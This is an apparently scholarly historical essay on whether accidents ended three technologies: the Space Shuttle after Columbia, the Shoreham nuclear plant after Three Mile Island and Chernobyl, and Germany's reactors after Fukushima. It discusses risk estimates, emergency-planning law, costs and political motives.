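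Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk of flying the Shuttle hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It fell sharply only after the accidents had shown engineers where the greatest dangers lay, and over the whole programme it dropped by almost a factor of ten. When NASA retired the Shuttle, it was therefore probably about as safe as it had ever been, which weakens the idea that it had become too dangerous to fly.

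The Shuttle was still dangerous. At a 1 in 85 risk of loss per flight, flying five times a year from 2011 to 2020 would have carried about a 45 per cent chance of another loss. Hamlin and colleagues attributed 31 per cent of the risk to small meteoroids and debris hitting the orbiter in space, which better foam could not reduce. They thought much of the rest would be hard to remove without changing the design.

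### Attempts to keep flying

Flights resumed in July 2005, but foam came off the tank again and NASA did not launch another Shuttle until July 2006. In August 2008 Russia went to war with Georgia, which made relying on Soyuz look worse. That autumn Congress ordered NASA to report on the cost and safety of flying beyond 2010.

NASA answered in April 2009 that adding three flights and continuing through 2012 would cost $4.7 billion, while adding 13 flights and continuing through 2015 would cost $14 billion. At NASA's own rate of 1 in 85 per flight, the shorter extension would have carried about a 3 per cent chance of losing a crew and the longer one about 14 per cent. NASA's independent safety panel opposed any extension because of the danger and because it would take money from the successor. NASA said that unless Congress provided extra funds, flying longer would delay the successor and move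 the gap to later years.

The need for recertification had helped fix the 2010 date in 2003, but by 2009 it was hardly an issue. Shuttle managers had decided after Columbia that complete recertification was not necessary for flying past 2010, and the 2009 study listed the remaining checks among its "minor issues". The cost of flying longer was harder to avoid, and changing course was becoming more difficult as contracts for making parts ended.

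The successor programme, Constellation, was in trouble by then. It included a new rocket and capsule for reaching orbit, and a larger rocket and a lander for the Moon. The first crewed flight had slipped from 2012 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of NASA* (2011). In October 2009 a review committee under Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, thought 2017 more likely. It concluded that NASA needed another $3 billion a year for any meaningful exploration by astronauts. In 2004 Bush had promised an extra $1 billion, but later budgets more than cancelled it.

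President Barack Obama proposed cancelling Constellation in February 2010. That spring several members of Congress from Texas and Florida, where much of the Shuttle workforce lived, introduced bills that would have allowed the Shuttle to keep flying. In late September Congress passed a law that replaced Constellation with a heavy rocket, a capsule and support for private companies that would carry astronauts to the station. The law allowed only one additional Shuttle mission, using a vehicle that NASA had been preparing as a rescue craft. Atlantis flew it in July 2011 with a crew of four instead of the usual six or seven. No other Shuttle was available to rescue them, so if Atlantis had been seriously damaged, they would have had to come home a few at a time on Soyuz.

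The last Shuttle flight ended when Atlantis landed on 21 July 2011. Bush had decided to retire the Shuttle to pay for a particular successor, and the retirement went ahead even though the government had given up that successor. For almost nine years NASA bought seats on Soyuz, at prices that rose above $80 million each. The next astronauts to reach orbit from American soil flew on 30 May 2020 in a capsule built by the private company SpaceX. In October 2018 a Soyuz carrying one American and one Russian had failed soon after launch. Both landed safely, but for several weeks no country could send a crew to the station. Russia never used the seats as Armitage had feared, even after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014.

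### Whether Columbia ended the Shuttle

The case that Columbia ended the Shuttle rests mainly on NASA's plans. In January 2003 the agency expected to fly the Shuttle until 2020, and the space station depended on it for supplies as well as construction. Smith (2011), a space-policy commentator, points out in *Eight Years After Columbia, Nation Still Lacks Consensus* that the station's designers had counted on the Shuttle's large cargo bay throughout the station's life. The Shuttle would therefore have had work for as long as the station flew. Senior White House officials had shown no interest in changing these plans, and it took the accident to get them to meet.

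The accident also made it easier to win over the Shuttle's natural defenders. Bush offered NASA missions to the Moon and Mars when he announced the Shuttle's retirement. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, two of NASA's largest contractors, helped promote the new programme because they hoped to build it. The serious attempts to save the Shuttle came between 2008 and 2010, when its replacement was behind schedule and thousands of workers were about to lose their jobs.

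On the other reading, the Shuttle's end was already coming and Columbia only set the date. Smith writes that the accident "hastened" the end, and that some of those who welcomed the Shuttle's retirement had long regarded it as a disappointment and a drain on NASA's budget. The government had tried four times to develop a successor, and until 2001 NASA had planned to retire the Shuttle in 2012, only a year after it actually stopped flying. In July 2003, before the Board had reported, officials agreed to retire the Shuttle once the station was complete, with money as well as safety in mind.

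That argument explains why retirement was acceptable better than it explains the date. NASA's earlier retirement dates had always depended on having a replacement for the Shuttle, and the agency had postponed them when the replacement failed. Following that practice, Constellation's troubles would have been a reason to keep flying the Shuttle. The agreement of July 2003 also does not show what would have happened without the Columbia accident, since the officials who reached it were meeting because of the accident.

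The Shuttle was easier to retire after Columbia than after Challenger. In 1986 it was only five years old, it had not begun building the space station, and the government had no plan for what NASA should do next. After the 2003 accident, finishing the station gave the Shuttle a last job with a foreseeable end, and NASA had a new goal that needed the money. Without Columbia, the Shuttle would probably have flown for several more years, perhaps well into the second half of the 2010s, and another crash might well have decided when it stopped. At NASA's earlier estimate of a 1 in 67 chance of losing an orbiter on each flight, five flights a year from 2003 until 2020 would have carried about a 72 per cent chance of losing another.

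## The Shoreham nuclear plant and Chernobyl

The Shoreham nuclear plant belonged to a private company, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), so no minister or president could simply cancel it. LILCO supplied electricity to most of Long Island, which stretches more than 100 miles east from New York City. It spent about $5.6 billion building the reactor on the island's north shore and tested it at low power. In February 1989, before selling any electricity from the plant, LILCO agreed to transfer it to New York State for one dollar. Two months later the federal government licensed the plant to run at full power.

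People often attribute Shoreham's closure to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The accident frightened many people on Long Island, and within three months the state had created the authority that later dismantled the plant. But Suffolk County, where the plant stood, had been refusing to cooperate since February 1983. Federal rules adopted after the much smaller 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, gave that refusal force.

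### Emergency plans after Three Mile Island

The federal Atomic Energy Commission alone regulated the safety of American reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over. A company needed the agency's permit to build a plant and then its licence to run it. Local governments could speak at the hearings but had no vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988), explaining a later rule change, wrote that before 1979 regulators had paid little attention to plans for protecting people outside a plant. They had assumed that sound engineering and management would make such plans unnecessary.

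On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but for several days officials could not agree on who should leave. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to go, a group of a few thousand, but well over 100,000 people left. The accident deepened a slump in reactor orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted in a later case that a presidential commission had recommended that states have emergency plans before a plant got its licence.

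Congress wrote a version of that recommendation into law in June 1980, and the agency issued *Emergency Planning* (1980) in August. The new rules allowed it to license a reactor only if it found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. A company had to show how it would warn, shelter or evacuate people within about ten miles of the plant, and how it would protect food and milk within about fifty. Many of the 16 standards for these plans assumed that police, schools and county officials would take part.

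Neither Congress nor the agency meant to give those officials a veto. The 1980 law allowed the agency to accept a plan written by the state, the county or the company, as long as it protected the public. The agency conceded that some reactors might be unable to run because local governments did nothing, but it thought this no different in kind from the powers states already had to obstruct a plant. In practice, the county could still obstruct the plant by withholding its police and bus drivers, because the company would then have to prove that it could manage without them.

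### How Suffolk County turned against the plant

Suffolk County at first supported the reactor. In 1970 the county executive spoke in favour of a construction permit. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, his successor signed an understanding with LILCO about emergency planning. A state court ruling kept in John Roberts's White House file *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986) describes what happened next. In March 1981 the county agreed to write the emergency plan and LILCO agreed to pay the $245,000 cost. Less than a year later the county decided to return the first $150,000, because taking the company's money looked like a conflict of interest. County planners then wrote their own plan, and the county legislature held hearings on it in January 1983.

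On 17 February 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the area, according to *Nuclear Waste* (Bolger and Twarowski, 2009), a history of the dispute in the Long Island Press. It resolved that the county would adopt no plan because none could protect residents. Mario Cuomo, who had become governor of New York the month before, ordered state officials not to approve any plan sponsored by LILCO. After a commission he appointed studied the plant, he announced that the state would not adopt a plan either.

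Opponents argued that Long Island's shape made evacuation impractical. Its bridges and tunnels are all at the western end, so people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the reactor to leave the island. LILCO answered that it would only need to evacuate the area within ten miles of the plant. But people further out might also have fled and blocked the roads. In Pennsylvania, many more people had fled than the few thousand the governor advised to leave.

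Political opposition also contributed to the plant's closure. In June 1979 about 15,000 people protested at the plant, and police arrested more than 500. Opponents then went door to door and ran candidates for the county legislature. Mike Dawidziak, a political consultant who worked with them, told the local broadcaster News 12 that the legislature had gone from 16 to 2 in favour of the plant to 17 to 1 against it.

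The cost had meanwhile become a scandal. In 1965 LILCO had expected to spend $65 million to $75 million. By 1969 it planned a larger, 820-megawatt reactor, which it expected to finish in 1975 for $217 million. When construction began in 1973, the estimate was $560 million, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). American prices roughly tripled between 1969 and 1985, but even after adjusting for inflation, the final cost was nearly nine times the 1969 estimate for a plant of the same size.

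LILCO blamed the rest mainly on high interest rates and new federal rules, which forced it to tear out finished work. Davis repeats this explanation in *Showdown at Shoreham* (2018), written for the American Nuclear Society, and adds that opponents prolonged the hearings. State auditors in 1984 blamed gross mismanagement. Both explanations were partly right. In December 1985 the Public Service Commission, which set New York's electricity prices, attributed $1.4 billion of the cost, a quarter of the total, to management's mistakes. Interest made up another $2 billion and grew each year the plant stood idle.

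### The company's own plan

LILCO wrote an emergency plan that did not depend on the county's participation. More than 1,300 LILCO employees and consultants would run the response to an accident. They would sound 89 sirens, post 193 traffic guides at 147 points and turn a two-mile stretch of road into a one-way street. They would also evacuate about 160 square miles and decide when residents could safely return.

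The state and the county sued in March 1984, joined by the town of Southampton. In February 1985 a state judge ruled that LILCO, an electric utility, could not lawfully carry out the plan, because directing traffic and declaring an emergency were police powers that belonged to the state and the local governments it chose. The judge also noted LILCO's complaint that officials who refused to plan for an accident were failing in their duty to residents, but left the company to raise it in another court or with the voters.

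The ruling made the county's refusal much more powerful, because federal law let a company submit its own plan but state law now stopped the company from carrying it out. That spring, a year before Chernobyl, a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also rejected LILCO's plan. Nothing in the record indicated that the state or county would ever take part, and the board said it could not speculate about what they might do once the reactor was running.

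### Low-power tests, a hurricane and a White House memo

LILCO continued with the plant. It had finished the main construction in 1983, but the backup diesel generators failed in testing that year and took time to repair. A licence for low-power tests did not require a final decision on emergency plans, as the law review article *Emergency Offsite Planning* explains. In the summer of 1985 the company ran the reactor at up to 5 per cent of its capacity. The comptroller's auditors found that managers had expected to get a full licence and thought further delay would only cost more. Even this brief operation made the fuel and parts of the reactor radioactive, so closing the plant would now require a nuclear clean-up.

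Hurricane Gloria hit Long Island in late September. Some customers had no electricity for up to two weeks, while LILCO's chairman, William Catacosinos, stayed on holiday in Italy. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate then working for Cuomo, remembers people asking how a company that could not get the lights back on would deal with a nuclear accident. He thinks Cuomo's activism against Shoreham began with the storm, which he calls "the seismic event" in the plant's closure.

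The federal government tried to get around the county by scheduling an evacuation drill for 13 February 1986, in which federal employees would play the missing state and county officials. Suffolk County responded with a law that made it a crime to play a county official in such a test without the legislature's permission.

John Roberts, a White House lawyer who later became chief justice of the United States, had to advise on whether the Justice Department could object. This was difficult because Ronald Reagan had made a promise to William Carney, a Republican congressman from eastern Long Island. In a letter in October 1984, a few weeks before the presidential election, Reagan assured Carney that his administration did not favour imposing federal authority over state and local objections about the adequacy of an evacuation plan.

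In his memo of 22 January 1986, Roberts argued that the promise did not cover what Suffolk was doing. The county was resisting "any plan for emergency evacuation, and any test", which he thought was different from making specific objections and having federal officials override them. He also denied that the president had given up the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over local law. He thought the department could send its letter and sue if the county did not give way.

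Roberts's distinction left out the county's main claim, that no plan could work. If that was true, objecting to the details of one would be pointless. But the county was also trying to prevent a drill that might have tested the claim. Alfonse D'Amato, a New York senator and a Republican like Reagan, opposed the federal position, calling the exercise a "usurpation" of state and local rights. The drill went ahead that winter, and the county still refused to plan.

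### Chernobyl and the new power authority

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on one of its four reactors. They had let its power fall too low, pulled out nearly all the control rods and switched off some of the automatic protections. Because of a flaw in the design, the nuclear reaction sped up at low power when cooling water turned to steam. Power surged within seconds, and explosions tore the reactor open. It burned for about ten days and spread radioactive material across much of Europe.

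Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from several thousand to tens of thousands. The day after the accident, the Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town, where 49,000 people lived, and they eventually moved more than 300,000 people. They did not publicly admit the accident until 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout.

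Shoreham could not have failed in quite the same way as Chernobyl. Its reactor was a different type, in which losing water slows the reaction, and it had a containment structure that Chernobyl lacked. Matthew Cordaro, the LILCO executive in charge of emergency planning, said that opponents "seize[d] upon" the accident despite these differences. Nora Bredes, who led the Shoreham Opponents Coalition, sent out a leaflet that asked on the front whether Shoreham was safer than Chernobyl and answered "Nyet!" inside.

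In July the state legislature passed the *Long Island Power Authority Act* (1986), which created a public body, LIPA, with power to buy LILCO or take it over by compulsory purchase. One of the act's two stated purposes was to close Shoreham, according to the state's later *Legislative commission on the future of the Long Island Power Authority*. The legislature gave its reasons at length and did not include Chernobyl among them. It said that electricity cost too much, that customers had lost confidence in LILCO, and that the company had been imprudent to start the plant and then to continue building it. It also said that LILCO had stopped paying dividends and might not survive.

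### Weakening the local veto

In July 1986, federal regulators overturned their licensing board's reasoning and said that a company's emergency plan could pass without local help. They reasoned that in a serious accident at Shoreham, state and county officials would do their best to protect people, and would use LILCO's plan because it was the only one they had. The agency called this view the "realism doctrine".

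In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to make the doctrine part of its rules. About 11,500 people sent letters, another 27,000 signed form letters and some 16,300 signed petitions. Shoreham and Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire, were the only reactors awaiting a licence where neighbouring governments refused to take part in emergency planning. In August the House of Representatives voted 261 to 160 against an amendment to exempt both plants from the rule. The commission adopted the rule that autumn, and it took effect on 3 December.

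Under the new rule, regulators could presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan in a real emergency. Opponents could challenge the presumption, for example by producing a workable plan of their own. This was awkward for Suffolk, whose whole case was that no workable plan could exist.

New York, Suffolk County and Massachusetts asked the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike the rule down. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States* (1988), the judges accepted it as reasonable. They wrote that a government's refusal to plan did not indicate how it would act after an accident. That is probably true, but it leaves open how well officials would carry out a plan they had never rehearsed. The court had to decide only whether the regulators' judgement was defensible, and it left room for challenges over individual plants.

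### The two settlements

The new rule threatened the county's main means of blocking the plant, and the state turned to financial pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, the state's efforts to close the plant accelerated after the rule changed. A federal licence would allow LILCO to run Shoreham but not oblige it to. The company was close to bankruptcy and needed price increases to recover, and only the state could approve them. LIPA could also threaten to take the company over. It offered to buy LILCO's shares in March, April and May 1988, raising its bid from $8.75 to $12 a share, but the board refused each offer.

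At the end of May, Cuomo announced a settlement. LILCO would give up Shoreham for one dollar and pay more than $400 million to dismantle it. The state would drop the takeover and guarantee the company price rises of 5 per cent in each of the next three years. "We have gotten everything we wanted," Cuomo said. Critics attacked the deal as too expensive for customers, and it never took effect.

LILCO's position worsened while the two sides were still bargaining. Suffolk County had sued LILCO under a federal racketeering law, arguing that the company had lied to the state about the plant to win price rises, and a jury found against the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989) reported that the case could have bankrupted LILCO. On 14 February 1989, lawyers signed a settlement that proposed cutting customers' bills by $400 million, but they disagreed on whether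 it would close Shoreham.

Two weeks later, on 28 February, Cuomo and Catacosinos signed a second agreement on the plant itself. LILCO promised never to run it, even if the plant received a federal licence. The price was again one dollar, and this time the company could expect about ten years of rate increases.

On 20 April the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 4 to 0 to grant the full licence. Shoreham was the first American plant to receive one on the basis of a company's own emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. *All Dressed Up and No Place to Glow* (Lochbaum, 2012) reports that the New York Daily News compared the decision to holding a farewell party for the Titanic after it had hit the iceberg. LILCO's shareholders approved the sale in June.

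The federal government continued to resist, joining local contractors and others who challenged the agreement in court. They lost in the New York Court of Appeals in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991). In February 1992 federal regulators let LILCO transfer the licence to LIPA. Workers dismantled the reactor between June 1992 and late 1994, on time and for about $181.5 million, after which reversing the decision would have required building a new reactor.

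### Who paid

| Cost | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost that LILCO could recover | $4.2 billion | Customers, over 40 years |
| Construction cost that regulators disallowed | $1.4 billion | Shareholders, less a tax deduction |
| Dismantling, other closing costs and local taxes | $965 million | Customers |

LILCO could deduct more than $780 million of the disallowed cost from its taxable income. At the federal corporate tax rate of 34 per cent that applied from 1988, the deduction would save the company about $265 million, in effect at other taxpayers' expense. LILCO replied that it would have received a similar allowance for wear and tear if the plant had run. Its shareholders had also gone five years without dividends, a loss the company valued at about $1 billion.

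Bolger and Twarowski describe a 3 per cent surcharge on electricity bills for 30 years, but customers also paid for Shoreham in less visible ways. According to LILCO figures published by the state auditors, Shoreham accounted for 32 per cent of the average household bill in 1994, or $424. Between February 1989 and December 1993 regulators approved six price rises, which together raised prices by about 31 per cent. In the summer of 1994 LILCO's customers paid 18 cents a kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the national average and more than the customers of any other company on the auditors' list.

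Customers also paid local taxes on a plant that produced nothing. These and similar payments made up $418 million of the closing costs. The local school district had drawn about $32 million of its $40 million budget from Shoreham, so the families who lived nearest had a financial reason to want the plant.

In 1998 LIPA took over LILCO and refinanced about $3.2 billion of the company's debt, most of it from Shoreham. Newsday reported that LIPA expected to pay off the last of its debt from the takeover in 2026, about 37 years after the agreement to close the plant.

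Closing the Shoreham plant did not save LILCO's customers the cost of building it. Regulators had already decided that customers would pay $4.2 billion of that cost, and closing the plant added nearly $1 billion more. Customers also lost the roughly 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year that the reactor would have produced at 70 per cent of its capacity, although Long Island turned out not to need new generating capacity until at least 2005. The plant's expense explains why people wanted to be rid of LILCO, but they also wanted to be rid of the finished reactor because many of them thought it was dangerous.

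### Whether Chernobyl closed Shoreham

That fear was strong before Chernobyl. In a 1984 Newsday poll, nearly two-thirds of respondents said Shoreham should not operate, and 56 per cent cited safety. By the end of 1985 the county and state had refused to plan, a state judge had barred LILCO from acting alone and federal licensing judges had rejected its plan. In June 1986, less than two months after Chernobyl, a panel studying a state takeover of LILCO concluded that it could save customers about $3 billion over 15 years. The panel had probably begun work before the accident.

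The legislature's silence about Chernobyl is weaker evidence of its motives than it looks. In 1983 the Supreme Court had ruled in a California case that a state could block nuclear plants for economic reasons but could not regulate their radiation safety, which was a federal matter. The drafters of New York's law therefore had good reason to write about electricity prices and leave out reactor accidents, even if legislators were worried about them.

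The timing suggests that the accident helped. The legislature acted within three months, and the state auditors reported a widespread belief that Chernobyl had heightened residents' fears. Patrick Halpin, a former county executive, said the accident had turned a theoretical possibility into "something that actually happened". But Hurricane Gloria had come seven months before Chernobyl, and the act's complaints about reliability fit a power cut at least as well as a nuclear accident. Without polls from just before and just after Chernobyl, nobody can separate the two effects with confidence.

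Participants' memories do not settle the question either. Kessel told Bolger and Twarowski that Three Mile Island was "the first dagger", Chernobyl the second and Hurricane Gloria the last, although Gloria came before Chernobyl. He may have been ranking them by importance. Peter Maniscalco, a protester who camped near the plant for weeks in 1989, thought "LILCO lost more than we won".

Chernobyl may have triggered the 1986 act, but it was probably not necessary for the closure. The county and state would still have refused to plan, LILCO would still have been short of money, and the state could have created a power authority a year or two later. The accident also did not sway the officials with the most direct power over reactors. In the months after it, federal regulators weakened the local veto, and the House refused to stop them.

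Three Mile Island probably mattered more than Chernobyl, although it killed nobody. Under the rules that applied before 1979, Shoreham would not have needed a plan to evacuate people living nearby, and LILCO could probably have opened it in 1985 once the generators worked. The new rules let a county hold up the licence for years, while interest on the company's debts mounted and it came to need more help from the state.

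### Seabrook

The Seabrook plant, on the coast of New Hampshire, faced similar opponents to Shoreham, but the outcome was different. Its main owner, the Public Service Company of New Hampshire, finished the reactor in 1986. The plant was about two miles from Massachusetts, and six of that state's towns lay within ten miles of it. In September 1986 Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, cited Chernobyl when he announced that he would not submit emergency plans for those towns. The accident therefore played a clearer part in his refusal than in Suffolk County's, which came three years earlier.

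Seabrook's owners wrote their own plan for the Massachusetts towns, relying on the 1987 rule. After the appeals court upheld the rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent the ruling to the licensing judges handling Seabrook. The commission granted a full licence in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation that August.

Massachusetts could withhold its police but had little other leverage. It was not the host state, did not set the main owner's prices, and had no authority like LIPA that could buy the company. New Hampshire had that kind of leverage, but its governor, John Sununu, wanted the plant open. The state took part in planning for its side of the border, although some towns there objected.

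The delay hurt Seabrook's owner, the Public Service Company, nearly as much as it had hurt LILCO. New Hampshire did not let a company charge customers for a plant until it was running, and the Public Service Company went bankrupt in January 1988. The state agreed to let Northeast Utilities take the company over and raise prices by 5.5 per cent a year for seven years, or about 45 per cent in all, although the bankruptcy might have given it a chance to close Seabrook on terms like Cuomo's. Customers got a working reactor, with a licence that now runs until 2050.

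## Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima

Germany's parliament voted on 30 June 2011 to close the country's 17 nuclear reactors, less than four months after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors had produced 22 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2010, and the last three stopped on 15 April 2023. Germany had first passed a phase-out law in 2002, under a government of Social Democrats and Greens, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in December 2010, three months before the accident.

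### The protest movement and the 2002 law

In the 1950s all the main German parties supported nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1959 made promoting it an aim of the state, and companies built 32 commercial reactors between 1962 and 1989. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) dates the organised opposition to the early 1970s. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, for nine months. Left-wing academics and conservative farmers worked together there, which gave the movement contacts in parties that seldom agreed.

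Residents also sued, but usually lost. State governments did more to stop reactors. The states license and supervise nuclear plants under federal law, and some refused permits for projects that had survived in court. Such refusals ended the Wyhl project and kept a finished reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, from ever running.

The Greens, a party that grew largely out of this movement, entered the national parliament, the Bundestag, in 1983. In 1984 they introduced a bill to close every nuclear installation in the country. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany in 1986. Within months, and 24 years before Fukushima, the Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, introduced their own bill to end nuclear power, which they had supported until then. The Bundestag rejected both bills.

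The Social Democrats and Greens won power in 1998. In 2000 they agreed phase-out terms with the nuclear plants' owners, and parliament turned the agreement into law in 2002. The law banned new plants and gave each existing reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer unused allowances from old reactors to newer ones, which rewarded closing old reactors early. The law set no closing dates, but at normal output the last reactor would have used up its allowance in about 2022.

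Merkel, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in 2005 in a coalition with the Social Democrats, and the phase-out law stayed in place. In 2009 she formed a new government with the Free Democrats, a pro-business party. Both parties wanted to keep the reactors as a "bridge" until renewable energy could take over. In September 2010 the government reached a new deal with the four owners, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall. Reactors built before 1980 received enough extra allowance to run for about eight more years, and newer ones enough for 14. In return, the companies would pay a new tax on nuclear fuel. Under the 2010 law, the last plant would have closed by 2036, according to the German broadcaster DW.

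Before the accident, Germans were divided over nuclear energy in opinion polls. In Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, German support rose from 38 per cent in 2005 to 46 per cent in 2008, when almost the same share was against it. More Germans opposed building new reactors: 73 per cent in a 2005 GlobeScan poll, and 90 per cent in the summer after Fukushima. Polls in the autumn of 2010 generally found a majority against extending reactor lifetimes, and tens of thousands of people marched against the extension in Berlin that September.

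The extension also faced a legal challenge. In February 2011, several states run by Social Democrats went to the Constitutional Court because the government had passed the extension without seeking the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. Merkel's environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, had argued for a shorter extension.

### Sixteen weeks in 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but the earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the emergency generators. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, and without electricity the operators could not cool it. All three cores melted within days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the buildings.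 Well over 100,000 people left their homes. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people. Nobody died of radiation sickness, but the evacuation contributed to many deaths among elderly and ill people.

Opponents of nuclear power in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg had already planned a demonstration for the next day. They formed a 45-kilometre human chain from Stuttgart, the state capital, to the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant. The state was due to hold an election on 27 March.

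On 14 March Merkel suspended the lifetime extension for three months. The next day she agreed with the leaders of the five states that had working reactors to shut the seven oldest while experts checked all 17. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service and had to stay shut. The moratorium needed no vote in parliament because the state ministries issued the orders under a clause of the Nuclear Energy Act that let them temporarily stop a plant if it was dangerous. Christian Democrats or their Bavarian allies led all five states, so none resisted.

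On 24 March the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published minutes of a meeting between industry leaders and the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, held on the day Merkel announced the moratorium. According to the minutes, Brüderle told them that the coming state elections put politicians under pressure and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. Brüderle said the minutes were wrong, and the head of the industry federation that had produced them resigned. On 27 March the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg after 58 years in government there. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 per cent and went on to lead a German state government for the first time.

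Merkel had meanwhile asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of engineers and scientists, reviewed how each reactor would cope with earthquakes, floods, power failure, aircraft crashes and terrorist attacks. It found that German plants had taken more precautions than Fukushima over electricity supply and flooding, according to the environment ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*. It could not rank the plants' safety by age, because the owners had fitted some older ones with extra emergency systems. No plant met the highest standard on every test, but the commission's chairman, Rudolf Wieland, said they showed "a great degree of robustness", The Local reported. The report made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors permanently, according to the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment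 agency.

The second body, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, was new. It met from 4 April to 28 May under Klaus Töpfer, a former Christian Democrat environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the head of Germany's main research funding body. Its 17 members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, the chairman of the chemical company BASF and the leader of the mining and energy workers' union, but no representatives of the four reactor owners.

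The Ethics Commission's report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), described two views of nuclear risk. Some members thought a nuclear catastrophe would be so large and lasting that nobody could weigh it against the benefits of cheap electricity. Others thought people should compare the risks of every energy source, as they do with other technologies. Both groups concluded that Germany should stop using nuclear power, because less risky sources could replace it. The commission thought this possible within ten years. Winter calls it a bold step, given how uncertain the forecasts of supply, prices and emissions were.

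The two reports did not contradict each other, because the engineers had examined how the reactors would respond to particular events, while the Ethics Commission had considered whether the country should accept the remaining risk if it had alternatives. The government could use the commission's answer to justify a closure that the engineers had not recommended.

On 30 June the Bundestag passed the law by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions. The Greens voted for it after a special party conference, and most of the votes against came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. The law withdrew the allowances added in 2010, closed eight reactors at once and gave the other nine fixed closing dates. The capacities and actual closing dates in the table come from *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for two pro-nuclear organisations.

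| Closed | Reactors | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 8 | 8,422 |
| June 2015 | 1 | 1,275 |
| December 2017 | 1 | 1,284 |
| December 2019 | 1 | 1,402 |
| December 2021 | 3 | 4,058 |
| April 2023 (planned for December 2022) | 3 | 4,055 |
| Total | 17 | 20,496 |

The eight reactors that closed first made up about 41 per cent of Germany's nuclear capacity. Brunsbüttel had been idle since 2007 and Krümmel since 2009, both after technical faults, so the immediate loss of electricity was smaller than the capacity figure suggests.

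### Why the government changed course

Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, reviews the many published explanations of the phase-out and sides with those based on party competition. The Greens had "owned" the nuclear issue since the 1980s, meaning that voters who cared about it thought of them first. Seven states held elections in 2011, and by adopting the phase-out that year, Merkel took away the Greens' strongest issue. In the 2013 federal election, her party won its highest share of the vote since 1990, while the Greens lost ground. Schneider also cites Tratzmiller (2018), who interviewed senior experts and concluded that the government acted because the Greens had made nuclear power a central campaign issue.

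Schneider also cites how politicians behaved afterwards. Markus Söder, then Bavaria's environment minister, was among the first to demand a moratorium in 2011 and later became a prominent critic of the phase-out. According to Schneider, Söder changed his positions before important elections and in line with the polls. This is good evidence about Söder but weaker evidence about Merkel, who still defended the decision in her 2024 memoir. She mentions the state elections and the human chain there, and recalls feeling that "we can't just carry on as before". Her account is equally consistent with concern about votes and concern about nuclear safety.

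Haunss, Dietz and Nullmeier (2013) doubted that Merkel had acted to save her party in Baden-Württemberg, because a state election was a secondary matter for federal strategy. The timing partly supports them, since her party had already lost the state by June, when the government could have let the moratorium lapse but chose a permanent exit. This objection does not refute Schneider's version of the electoral argument, which concerns the Greens' national strength over several years.

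Merkel said she was ending nuclear power because she had changed her mind about the risk. She argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany had to reconsider nuclear power. German law lends weight to this argument. In 1978 the Constitutional Court ruled in the Kalkar reactor case that nobody could demand absolute safety and that society had to accept a "residual risk". Winter explains that regulators had put a core melt with a leaking containment in that category because they thought its probability was below about one in a million per reactor per year. At Fukushima, three reactor cores melted within a week. The German plants had not changed, but people had good reason to trust such estimates less.

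Several researchers have tried to trace the change by recording which politicians and organisations supported which demands in newspapers. Haunss and colleagues and, separately, Rinscheid (2015) found the same pattern. Before the accident, the governing parties supported nuclear power, while the opposition and many citizens' groups opposed it. Afterwards, almost everyone in government and civil society opposed it. Rinscheid and colleagues (2020) took this as a real change of belief by Merkel, Röttgen, Söder and others. Schneider raises the objection, which is hard to answer, that nobody can tell from public statements whether a politician has learned something or is following the polls.

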